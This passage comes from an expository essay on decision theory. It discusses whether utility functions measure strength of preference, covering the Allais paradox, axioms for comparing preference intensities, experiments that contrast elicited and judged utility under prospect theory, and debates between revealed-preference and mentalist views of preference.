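½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y),

and rearranging gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

A difference in utility has to get its meaning from the conditions behind the theorem, and those conditions refer only to preferences between gambles. Luce and Raiffa denied that the second line shows that the person prefers w to x more strongly than they prefer y to z, and Baccelli and Mongin agree with them. In the holiday example, the gap from home to the coast is 0.75 and the gap from the coast to the mountains is 0.25. On their view, it doesn't follow that the person cares three times as much about getting away from home as about going to the mountains instead of the coast. One could add a condition that links gambles to strength of preference, but one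 would then have to argue for it.

Luce and Raiffa's last warning was about comparing utilities between people. In *Utilities*, Alice and Bob both rate a book as equal to a 75% chance of their favourite and a 25% chance of their least favourite, so it scores 75% of the way up both their scales. But Alice might love every book on the list while Bob finds even the best one miserable. The procedure sets each person's endpoints separately, so adding their scores requires a further assumption about how the scales compare.

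### Fading desire or dislike of risk

Even for one person, choices between gambles reflect both how much they value different amounts of money and how they feel about risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between 40 pounds for certain and an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then u(40) = 0.5. This may be because the first 40 pounds are worth as much to this person as the next 60, as Bernoulli would have said. It could also be because every pound is worth the same to them and they dislike risk.

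To keep the two apart, let v(x) be how much a person wants x pounds, assuming for the moment that this is a real quantity, and let φ describe how they treat risk, so that u(x) = φ(v(x)). If φ(t) = t, risk makes no difference beyond the chances themselves. Here are three people who could give the same answer:

| Person | Desire for money, v(x) | Treatment of risk, φ(t) | v(40) | u(40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
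| Priya | (x/100)^0.76 | t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tom | x/100 | t^0.76 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lena | (x/100)^0.87 | t^0.87 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Priya wants each extra pound less than the last, and she has no special attitude to risk. Tom wants each extra pound as much as the last, but he is cautious. Lena has some of Priya's fading desire for money and some of Tom's caution. Apart from rounding, all three have the same u for every sum up to 100 pounds, so they would make the same choices between any gambles over these sums. Someone who enjoys risk could also give the same answer about the 40 pounds, if their desire for money faded fast enough.

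Economists usually describe all such people as risk averse and represent this with a utility function that flattens out as money increases. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the case of someone who takes 100 pounds over a 20% chance of 1,000. Utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for nothing, 100 and 1,000 pounds fit this choice, since the gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8. The textbook calls it strange to treat caution and the fading value of money as two aspects of the same thing, which seems right. Combining them does no harm when predicting choices between gambles, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how much people want money. Separating them would require evidence that doesn't come from gambles, such as people's own judgements of which gain is bigger.

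### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais made the best-known challenge to independence in 1952. His two choices are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because the chances of winning in C and D are nearly the same (11% and 10%) and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function allows both. If expected utility is higher for A than for B, then

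u(100) > 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If it is higher for D than for C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two conclusions contradict each other. The table shows why independence is the condition in question. On tickets 1 to 89, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so by independence those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

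Mongin reviews five experiments from 1968 to 1979, all with small samples of between 19 and about 70 participants. In most of them, between 27% and 42% of people violated expected utility. In the experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had chosen their amounts to bring out the effect, 61% did. Carelessness is a poor explanation for these violations. If people were making slips, and were as likely to slip in one question as in the other, about as many would choose B and C as A and D, but most violators choose A and D.

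### Replies to Allais

One reply is that expected utility describes how people ought to choose. Samuelson had already given up the theory as a description of real people at a conference in Paris in May 1952, before Allais published his example, so the experiments did not force this reply. Of the main participants, only Friedman tried to defend the theory as a description. According to Mongin, Allais meant his example to challenge the claim about how people ought to choose, by showing that a rational person could choose A and D.

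Allais had caught Savage himself violating the theory in a conversation at the conference. In his book of 1954, Savage answered by laying out the choices as numbered tickets. He reported that he still preferred A to B but now preferred C to D, and he felt that he had corrected an error. If most people reacted like Savage, the violations would look like mistakes that people correct on reflection. Four studies from 1968 to 1979 gave people reasons or rules to think about. The earliest, by Kenneth MacCrimmon, found that the paradox disappeared on reflection, but the other three found that it persisted. In the most thorough, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to score rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average, people scored a rule favouring certainty higher than rules based on expected utility. The scores are hard to interpret, because people gave high marks to nearly everything, and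 even the ten whose choices fitted expected utility on Allais-type problems preferred the rival rule on average. Still, they hardly support the view that everyone accepts independence once they understand it.

A second defence splits the choice into stages. Suppose someone first announces whether the ticket is between 1 and 89. If it isn't, the ticket holder chooses between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. This choice is the same whether tickets 1 to 89 would have paid 100 million or nothing. Someone who plans to play safe in one case and gamble in the other must therefore abandon one of the plans or choose differently between the same two options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* extends the point to nearly all violations of the conditions, which can lead a person through a series of choices to a worse result than one they could have had.

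The economist Mark Machina replied that the options may not really be the same, because a person may care about the risks they have already run. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright, because a toss is fair. Her preference is sensible, but it violates independence, under which no one should prefer a mixture of two outcomes to each of them. Once the coin has landed in Ben's favour, she has no reason to toss again, although her options look the same as before.

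Defenders of expected utility can account for the mother's preference by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him". Similarly, someone who draws ticket 100 in B gets nothing and is frustrated at having turned down a certain fortune, while someone who draws it in D gets nothing but is much less frustrated. If 500 million, 100 million and plain nothing have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, both of the usual choices are consistent with expected utility as long as nothing with frustration has a utility below −0.1.

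This saves the formula, but splitting outcomes finely enough could explain away any violation of it, just as it could remove Jack's cycle of preferences. Splitting outcomes also makes utility harder to measure. To find the utility of an outcome, we have to use it as a prize in many different gambles, and it is hard to see how we could offer "nothing, and the frustration of having turned down a certain fortune" to someone who had no certain fortune to turn down.

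The Allais choices violate independence only if we assume the principle of compound lotteries, so we can also keep independence and blame that principle. Mongin notes that most theorists have blamed independence, largely because doing so makes it easier to develop alternatives to expected utility.

Allais also discovered a related pattern that bears directly on the scale. If a person is indifferent between 40 pounds for certain and an even chance of 100, independence implies that they should still be indifferent when both chances are divided by ten, which leaves a 10% chance of 40 pounds and a 5% chance of 100. Many people who play safe when one option is certain prefer the bigger prize when both are unlikely, and experiments find this even more often than they find the Allais choices. If this person prefers the 5% chance of 100 pounds, the first question gives u(40) = 0.5 but the second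 gives u(40) < 0.5. Allais noticed such discrepancies in the answers to a questionnaire he sent out in 1952, and later experimenters found them repeatedly. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, traces how the confidence of the first experimenters gave way, from the mid-1970s, to doubts about whether the utilities they had measured meant anything.

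## The view that utility measures how strongly people prefer things

Priya, Tom and Lena make the same choices between gambles, although they differ in how much they want money. We could tell them apart by asking whether the first 40 pounds are worth as much to them as the next 60. Priya would say yes, and Tom would say the next 60 are worth more. Anyone who thinks this question has an answer believes that a preference has a strength as well as a direction, and utility might then measure that strength.

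People compare the strengths of their preferences without any training in economics. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, gives the example of a parent who prefers school A to school B more than school C to school D. The person who ranked coffee, tea, losing a finger and losing a hand could surely say at once whether they more strongly prefer coffee to tea or losing a finger to losing a hand. An ordinalist can restate this comparison as a ranking of combined outcomes, but the person would obviously rank them that way because they care more about the hand than about the coffee.

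Strength of preference could also explain why people waver. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond choice*, describe a participant in an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee ran in 1951. He could take or refuse a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning some number of cents and a one-third chance of losing 5. Each prize from 7 to 16 cents came up 14 times. He never took the bet for 7 cents, always took it for 16, and in between took it more often as the prize rose. If his preferences were only a ranking, we would expect him to switch at a single prize. The gradual change makes sense if his judgement was noisy and the noise could reverse weak preferences more easily than strong ones. Luce and Suppes, reviewing such theories in 1965, wrote that the idea of strength was "much too appealing to be abruptly dropped", and that every theory they examined included it.

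### Comparisons with four places

An ordinary preference relates two options, but a comparison of preference strength, such as "I prefer w to x at least as much as I prefer y to z", relates four and is written wx ≿ yz. Pareto had remarked that a consumer can tell which of two changes is more satisfying, but he left such comparisons out of his theory because he thought them too imprecise. The economist Ragnar Frisch expressed them in symbols in 1926 but did not prove that a utility function follows from them. Lange came across Pareto's remark and claimed in 1934 that it led to cardinal utility. Baccelli and Mongin recount that his proof was unsound and that the mathematician Franz Alt published a proper theorem in 1936. Alt's work stayed little known, so when Suppes and Winet returned to the problem in 1955, they cited Frisch and Lange but not Alt.

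All of them wanted a utility function u such that

wx ≿ yz exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Suppose Nadia has 10 days of paid holiday a year. We ask how many days would improve on 12 as much as 12 improves on 10, and she says 15. We then ask how many would improve on 15 by the same amount, and she says 19. We can now give 10, 12, 15 and 19 days the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Going from 10 days to 15 and going from 12 to 19 each raise her utility by 2, so she should judge these improvements equal. If she calls one of them larger, no utility function fits all her answers.

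The usual conditions for such a function are these:

- **Ranking.** The person can put all the changes in order of size, completely and transitively.
- **Reversal.** If going from x to w is a larger gain than going from z to y, then going back from w to x is a larger loss than going back from y to z.
- **Concatenation.** Gaps add up, so two successive improvements that are each at least as large as their counterparts are also at least as large taken together.
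- **Solvability.** Within the range of the options, one can always find an option that makes one gap equal to another.

Concatenation, the rule that Samuelson called arbitrary, matters most because it lets us count Nadia's steps, just as we measure a table by laying a ruler end to end. Solvability ensures that equal steps exist. Nadia could name 15 days because holidays come in small units, but a parent may find that no school is exactly as far above C as B is above D.

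When the options vary continuously, fewer conditions are enough. Hosoya (2021), in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, starts from a complete and transitive ranking of changes and adds three conditions. Consistency means that x is at least as good as y exactly when going from any z to x is at least as large an improvement as going from z to y. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the comparisons. In Nadia's case, the third condition, which Hosoya calls the crossover axiom, means that if going from 10 days to 12 equals going from 15 to 19, then going from 10 to 15 equals going from 12 to 19. Together, these conditions guarantee a continuous utility function, and any two such functions differ only by a positive affine transformation.

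Diminishing marginal utility, which ordinalists had to give up, is meaningful again. Nadia considers going from 10 to 12 days as large an improvement as going from 12 to 15, so two more days are worth less to her when she has 12 than when she has 10. Hosoya generalizes this to the condition that the first half of any change is at least as large an improvement as the second half. This condition holds exactly when the utility function is concave, meaning it never gets steeper.

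Even here, the scale is cardinal only relative to a formula for comparing improvements. Baccelli and Mongin point out that ratios can replace differences. If Nadia's scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the ratios of the new scores rank all her improvements in the same order as the differences between the old ones. Going from 10 days to 19 is three times as large an improvement as going from 10 to 12 on the old scores (3 against 1) and four times as large on the new ones (8 against 2). It is the larger improvement on both scales, and Baccelli and Mongin think this is enough for utility to represent strength of preference.

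### Strengths that do not add up

Samuelson's complaint about concatenation has more force when the options are few and separate, as schools are. Suppose a parent ranks four schools A, B, C and D from best to worst, and orders the gaps between them, from largest to smallest, as AD, BD, AC, BC, AB, CD. No utility function fits this ordering, even though every gap is larger than the gaps inside it. AC consists of AB and BC, while BD consists of BC and CD. Both contain BC, so AC should be larger than BD exactly when AB is larger than CD. But the parent ranks AB above CD and AC below BD.

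With four options and no ties, there are 16 ways to order the six gaps so that each gap is larger than any gap inside it. Utility differences can reproduce only 10 of them. Gerasimou, the source of the parent's ordering, reports that in general utility differences cannot reproduce most such orderings. For a finite set of options, they can reproduce an ordering exactly when it meets a condition called cancellation, but this condition involves chains of comparisons that get longer as options are added. Luce and Suppes admitted that they knew no simple way to summarize what it implies about choice behaviour.

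Gerasimou therefore gives a number to each pair of options instead of each option. The parent's six gaps can have the numbers 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each reversed pair gets the same number with a minus sign. The numbers only have to follow the parent's ordering of the gaps, in which each gap must be at least as large as any gap inside it. They need not add up. Any other numbers in the same order would do, as long as reversed pairs keep opposite signs, so strength of preference can itself be ordinal. A ranking of the schools determines only how each gap compares with the gaps inside it, and the parent's judgements determine the other comparisons.

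This representation does not imply, as cardinal utility does, that there is an exact ratio between how strongly someone prefers a to b and how strongly they prefer c to d. Gerasimou finds that implication hard to believe. If the utilities fill an interval, cardinal utility also implies that the person can compare differences between differences, and then differences between those, without end.

A defender of addition could reply that the parent has made a mistake. On this view, the parent might change an answer after seeing that AC and BD share the gap BC, just as people revise their answers when someone points out a cycle. I find this plausible for days of holiday or sums of money, where the steps are easy to see. It is less plausible for schools, because a parent may notice different things about each pair. In that case the parent's preferences differ in strength, but no utility function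 measures the strengths.

### Can choices show strength?

Lange and Alt relied on introspection, and Allen had objected that no act of choice could express comparisons between changes. Allais's 1952 questionnaire asked whether people's preference for inheriting 400 million rather than 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million rather than 100 million. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, Machina would have objected by asking what the question meant.

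Suppes saw nothing wrong with introspection, but he thought choices were more secure evidence. Baccelli and Mongin find that his work ties strength of preference to choice in three ways, based on gambles, on how often people choose an option, and on trades.

When gambles are used to compare preferences, a person's preference for w over x counts as stronger than their preference for y over z if they prefer an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. People may not take stated odds at face value, so Suppes and the philosopher Donald Davidson looked for an event that people consider as likely to happen as not. An event qualifies if a person doesn't care which of two prizes they get if it happens and which they get if it doesn't. Participants favoured heads or tails, and odd or even numbers, so the experimenters, now joined by the psychologist Siegel, used a die engraved with the nonsense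 syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. Their results did not settle whether people maximize expected utility. Luce and Raiffa objected that nothing about strength of preference follows from conditions on gambles, and a better die would not have answered that objection.

How often a person chooses one option over another doesn't measure the strength of their preference either. Suppose a preference for w over x counts as stronger than a preference for y over z if the person chooses w over x more often than y over z. Savage imagined a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. Yet he always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If frequencies measured strength, his two slight preferences would have to add up to this strong one, and they don't. Frequencies also cannot rise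 above 100%. Most people would always choose 5 dollars over nothing and 5,000 dollars over nothing, so by this measure 5 and 5,000 dollars would be equally good. So wavering like that of Mosteller and Nogee's participant depends on how hard two options are to compare, as well as on how far apart they are.

The trades are more promising. Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and who may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she swaps the toaster, her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster is stronger than her preference for the blender over the waxer. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that this is a real choice and that it concerns strength of preference. If both swaps would leave her worse off, an experimenter could either force her to choose or use the reversal condition to infer her answer from the reversed swaps.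 Suppes never ran the experiment, and in 1965 he and Luce knew of nobody who had.

The trade shows that Allen's objection was too strong, but it reveals the strengths of the housewife's separate preferences only if the value of each appliance does not depend on what else she owns. One swap leaves her with a waffle iron and a waxer, and the other leaves her with a toaster and a blender, so an ordinalist can describe her decision as a ranking of these two bundles. If she wants a toaster and a blender together for breakfast, she may swap the waxer even though the waffle iron would be the bigger improvement on its own. Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much she would pay for each swap, but this raises the same difficulty, because the value of money to her may depend on which appliances she has.

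### Asking people directly

If choices need such assumptions, it helps to know how good people's own judgements are. In 2009, Butler and colleagues had 138 people at the University of East Anglia choose between 100 pairs of gambles each, and paid each person according to one choice picked at random. For every pair, participants also moved a slider to show how much better they thought their choice was, from slightly to very much better. The slider's position did not affect their payment.

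The judgements were far from random. In one group, 39 of 68 people thought a 15% chance of 16 pounds only slightly better than a 15% chance of 15 pounds. When the better prize was 25 pounds, only 15 of them did. The judgements also showed differences that choices barely registered. In the same group, at least 90% of people preferred the safer gamble in each of these pairs, where any remaining chance pays nothing:

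| Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Gap in expected utility | People who found the safer gamble much or very much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £25, 50% chance of £12 | 60% chance of £25 | g | 44 of 68 |
| £12 for certain | 20% chance of £25 | 2g | 21 of 69 |
| 50% chance of £12 | 10% chance of £25 | g | 7 of 69 |

If u(0) = 0, then g is 0.5u(12) − 0.1u(25) in both the top and bottom rows, and the middle gap is twice that. Expected utility therefore implies that the middle preference is the strongest and the other two are equal, whatever a person's utility function. The judgements follow a quite different pattern, so they do not measure gaps in expected utility.

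The slider ratings may not purely measure strength of preference either. Participants moved the slider all the way to the end 1,359 times, and in 883 of these cases one gamble was plainly better, sometimes by only a pound or one percentage point. Some people were probably reporting how sure they were of being right. In later studies, Butler and colleagues found that an introductory example helped people distinguish confidence from strength of preference. They also tried to measure strength in money, but the results systematically conflicted with people's choices.

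### When the two scales coincide

Suppose a person's choices between gambles give a utility function u, and their judgements of how strongly they prefer things give a function v. Bouyssou and Vansnick worked out when u and v are the same apart from unit and zero point. If every gamble has a certain outcome that the person finds equally good, then u and v match in this way if and only if the person meets one condition. Whenever they are indifferent between y for certain and an even chance of x or z, they must judge the gap between x and y to be as large as the gap between y and z. For example, someone indifferent between 40 pounds for certain and an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing must find the first 40 pounds worth as much as the next 60. Priya meets this condition, but Tom does not.

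When there are only a few options, two sets of scores can put the gaps between options in the same order without being positive affine transformations of each other. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 1 and 4 are an example.

Allais maintained that if u existed at all, it had to equal v. One of his arguments used a weaker condition. If every prize in a gamble improves by the same amount in strength of preference, the certain outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble must improve by that amount too. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that, for smooth functions, this condition means that either u equals v or u is an exponential function of v, such as u = −e^(−cv) with c greater than zero for a cautious person. So a person can satisfy Allais's condition and still have an attitude to risk that is separate from how much they want the prizes.

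Experiments can test whether u and v coincide in real people. If they did, two methods based on quite different questions would give the same gaps, much as different kinds of thermometer agree about temperature. That would be evidence that both measure how much people want things, although the choice between differences and ratios would remain a convention. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that u includes an attitude to risk, that people judge strength of preference badly, or that expected utility is the wrong formula for extracting utility from choices.

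Most of the early experiments found large differences between u and v for the same person. When researchers asked participants about the differences, the participants attributed them to features of risky situations. But McCord and de Neufville noticed in 1983 that u and v differed about as much as two versions of u obtained from different questions about gambles. As long as measurements of u varied this much with the questions, a measured difference between u and v was weak evidence that the two really differed.

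### Prospect theory and the Cachan experiment

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory offers an explanation for these inconsistencies. It differs from expected utility in two main ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses usually weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People also do not take probabilities at face value. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, the theory replaces expected utility with

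w(p)U(x) + (1 − w(p))U(y),

where w(p) is the weight the person gives to the probability p. Experiments have found that, on average, people give a one-third chance a weight of about one third, but a two-thirds chance a weight of only about 0.51.

Suppose someone finds 51 pounds for certain as good as a two-thirds chance of 100 pounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, expected utility gives 51 pounds a utility u of 0.67, as if the person's desire for money faded quickly. If the two-thirds chance instead gets a weight w of 0.51, the utility U of 51 pounds is also 0.51, and each pound is worth about the same. Because w now accounts for the person's caution, U can match the judged strength of preference even when u does not.

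Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tested this on students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris. They recruited 50 and kept the answers of 47. The students received a flat fee, and their choices were hypothetical because the sums were large.

One set of questions used gambles. The experimenters looked for an amount t₁ such that a student was indifferent between these two:

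- a one-third chance of t₁ francs, and 1,000 francs otherwise;
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and 2,000 francs otherwise.

Under prospect theory, this indifference means that

w(⅓)[U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w(⅓))[U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

They then put t₁ in the place of 5,000 and looked for t₂, and continued up to t₆. The right-hand side never changes, so every step adds the same utility, however the student weights probabilities. The other set of questions involved no gambles. Students named an amount whose advantage over t₁ was as strong as that of t₁ over 5,000 francs, and then four further amounts in the same way. The average answers, in francs, were:

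| Utility | From gambles | From judged strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows agree by design. None of the differences in the other five rows was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211. Both columns show diminishing marginal utility overall, since the first step took 3,048 francs in each, while the last took 4,645 francs in the gamble column and 5,951 in the other.

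The students might have used the same rule of thumb for both sets of questions. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the gamble questions prompt people to compare strengths of preference, because each one sets a gain against the same disadvantage. So they also asked 34 of the students for sure amounts that were as good as various gambles. The resulting utilities agreed with those from the other two methods when the gambles had one-third chances, but not when they had two-thirds chances and the utilities were calculated using expected utility. On average, the students valued a two-thirds chance of the top amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise, at 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, this sum has a utility of 2/3, but in the first set of gambles that was the utility of about 18,000 francs. Under prospect theory, it has a utility of 0.51, close to the 0.5 found for about 14,200 francs in the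 first set. A test of all four sets of answers found a clear difference using expected utility (p = 0.001) but no significant difference using prospect theory (p = 0.6).

This is the best evidence here that utility can measure strength of preference, but it is not strong. All five judged amounts were higher than their counterparts, by 3,351 francs at the top, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference, though 34 students were enough to expose the failure of expected utility. A more serious problem is that the agreement is between averages. Analyses of individual students gave no significant results, and the correction for two-thirds chances assumed that everyone weights probabilities alike. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found in *Ever since Ellsberg* that how well expected utility and its rivals fit varies considerably from person to person, which makes a single correction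 doubtful. Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) ran a similar study in which the outcomes were the shares of time a person might spend with migraine. They did find that judged strength and choices between gambles gave similar results under prospect theory.

### Money now and money later

If utility measures how much people want money, it should also help explain choices that involve waiting. In *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) compared utility under risk with utility over time. They asked people what guaranteed amount was as good as a gamble, and what amount now was as good as one sum now and another later. They allowed for probability weighting and for people giving less weight to later payments.

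They analysed the answers of 65 students in Rotterdam and 50 in Paris. The sums went up to 1,000 euros in Rotterdam, with a delay of a year, and up to 200 euros in Paris, with a delay of six months. The Rotterdam choices were hypothetical, but each Paris student had a 1 in 20 chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real.

| | Rotterdam, risk | Rotterdam, time | Paris, risk | Paris, time |
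|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of half the largest gain, as a share of the utility of the whole | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% |
| Loss aversion (1 means none) | 1.99 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.15 |

The percentages come from the curves fitted to everyone's answers together. Under risk, the first half of the money was worth more than the second half, but over time the two halves were worth about the same. The shape of a student's curve for risk also did not predict the shape of their curve for time. The correlation for gains was 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, and for losses it was −0.12 and 0.05, none of them significantly different from zero.

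These results count against the idea that one utility function for money serves every purpose. They do not directly contradict the Cachan results, because nobody in Rotterdam or Paris judged strength of preference. The curve for time may be straight because people can save or borrow. They need not spend money on the day it arrives, so someone who plans to spread their spending has little reason to care how a total is divided between two dates. In that case, answers to questions about delayed payments would be poor evidence of how much people want money. In Paris, loss aversion also depended on whether the gain or the loss came later, which the formula for time does not allow.

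Another possibility is that the answer differs from person to person. *Exploring the Concept of Utility* reports fitting models to three experiments that involved both risk and delay. Many participants seemed to need separate utility functions for the two kinds of choice, but about as many did not. An average over such a group could hide this difference.

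## Whether preferences are choices or states of mind

The experimenters in Cachan, Rotterdam and Paris assumed that their students had preferences that the questions could uncover. A utility function can quantify preferences only if they exist, and economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Some think it is a pattern in what a person chooses, while others think it is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. The disagreement matters for strength of preference. Priya and Tom make the same choices between gambles, so anyone who thinks they want money differently must explain what the difference is.

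### Preferences as patterns of choice

Paul Samuelson began the choice-based approach in 1938. Pareto and Hicks had stopped using amounts of satisfaction, but they still explained purchases by a ranking that nobody can observe. Samuelson wanted to start from the purchases and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala's *Preferences*). He derived much of the standard theory of demand from one restriction, that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first.

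The buyer who had 60 to spend on bread and coffee bought 10 loaves at 3 each and 15 cups at 2 each. They could have bought 8 loaves and 17 cups for 58. Suppose a loaf later costs 2 and a cup costs 3, and the buyer now takes 8 loaves and 17 cups for 67. The old bundle would have cost 65. An observer can tell from the receipts alone that the buyer picked each bundle when they could have afforded the other, which breaks Samuelson's restriction.

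Samuelson later called the approach "revealed preference". The name covers a strict view, that preferences are just patterns of choice, and a moderate view, that choices are evidence of preferences. Guala notes that some historians now doubt whether Samuelson ever held the strict view.

In "The Case for Mindless Economics", circulated in 2005, the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote that a person prefers x to y if and only if they would choose x over y given the opportunity. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes them as calling "utility maximization" and "choice" synonymous. They were resisting behavioural economists, who wanted more psychology in economic models. On their view, only choices can count for or against an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, so a brain scan cannot refute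 an economic theory. A critical post on Econlib (2006) accepted the general principle, since no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to winning the argument by definition.

### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that help to cause what people do. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and his office has none. The paper also compares preferences to electrons, which are real although nobody observes them directly.

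Dietrich and List make two main objections to Gul and Pesendorfer. One is that the evidence available to a science grows. Physicists now detect particles that were once purely theoretical, and economists have no reason to rule out in advance what people say or how their bodies react as evidence. The other is that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were economists' only evidence, their theories could still be about what leads people to choose. Psychologists largely gave up behaviourism, the attempt to explain people by their behaviour alone, after Noam Chomsky criticized it in 1959. Children learning to speak hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that trial and error would produce, which is hard to explain without looking at how they process language.

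The comparison with archaeology shows that an economic theory could be about the mind, but Dietrich and List still have to show that it is. They rely on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays. On this view, a preference is whatever motivates a person to act, given their beliefs. Moscati objects that this amounts to declaring that anything a successful theory mentions is real. In a rival approach, people follow simple rules of thumb and preferences play no part. Functionalism doesn't help decide which theory describes what is in people's heads.

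In the philosopher Daniel Hausman's more demanding version of mentalism, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, in which a person has weighed everything they consider relevant, including moral commitments. If Ann has promised to share her ten pounds and cares about keeping promises, her preference for sharing already takes the promise into account. Moscati sides with the philosopher Erik Angner, who sees little sign that economists treat preferences as such thorough judgements. In practice, economists seem to treat them as something closer to plain desires.

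### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both views. He thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, which people can know about and use without knowing the chemistry. In his example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time he had a gut reaction, the second time he remembered the illness, and the third time he acted from habit. It is correct to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, although a different mechanism produced each refusal.

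The mechanism may not be psychological. Guala describes a university hiring committee whose preferences go in a circle, like those of the flat-hunter who takes whichever flat wins on two features out of three. Its three members rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. By majority vote, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith. The flat-hunter's cycle comes from a mental shortcut and could be removed by helping them weigh the features properly, but the university would have to change the committee's voting rules to remove the cycle they produce.

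Economists apply the theory of choice to households, and biologists apply it to animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala concludes that no single psychological theory is likely to explain all these preferences.

A functionalist could accept nearly everything in this account and still call the dispositions mental, even those of a committee. Guala replies that this would be useful only if one science of the mental explained people, committees and crabs together. He agrees that the causes are mainly psychological for individual people. So when the players in a game are people, his dispute with mentalists seems to be mostly about the word "mental".

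### The causal utility fallacy

The game theorist Ken Binmore extends Luce and Raiffa's warning about gambles to choices in general. A modeller gives an option a higher utility because a person would choose it. Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the person chooses the option because its utility is higher.

Binmore uses this point to settle the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam and Eve each choose Dove, which is cooperative, or Hawk, without knowing what the other will do. Here are their payoffs, with Adam's first:

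| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Eve does, Adam's payoff is higher if he plays Hawk, and the same is true of Eve. But if both play Hawk they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. Many writers have argued that rational players would therefore cooperate. Binmore thinks these writers have forgotten where the numbers come from. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his account at length, and it goes like this:

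1. Ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. He would choose Hawk, so give him a higher payoff for Hawk against Dove (4) than for Dove against Dove (3).
2. Ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Hawk. He would again choose Hawk, so give him a higher payoff for Hawk against Hawk (2) than for Dove against Hawk (1).
3. Adam would choose Hawk in both cases, so his choice does not depend on what he knows about Eve. If he is consistent, he will choose Hawk when he has to guess.

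On this account, advising Adam to play Dove contradicts the information used to build the table. If he would feel too guilty to exploit Eve's trust, he would choose Dove in step 1. The modeller should then have given him less than 3 for playing Hawk against Dove, and the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

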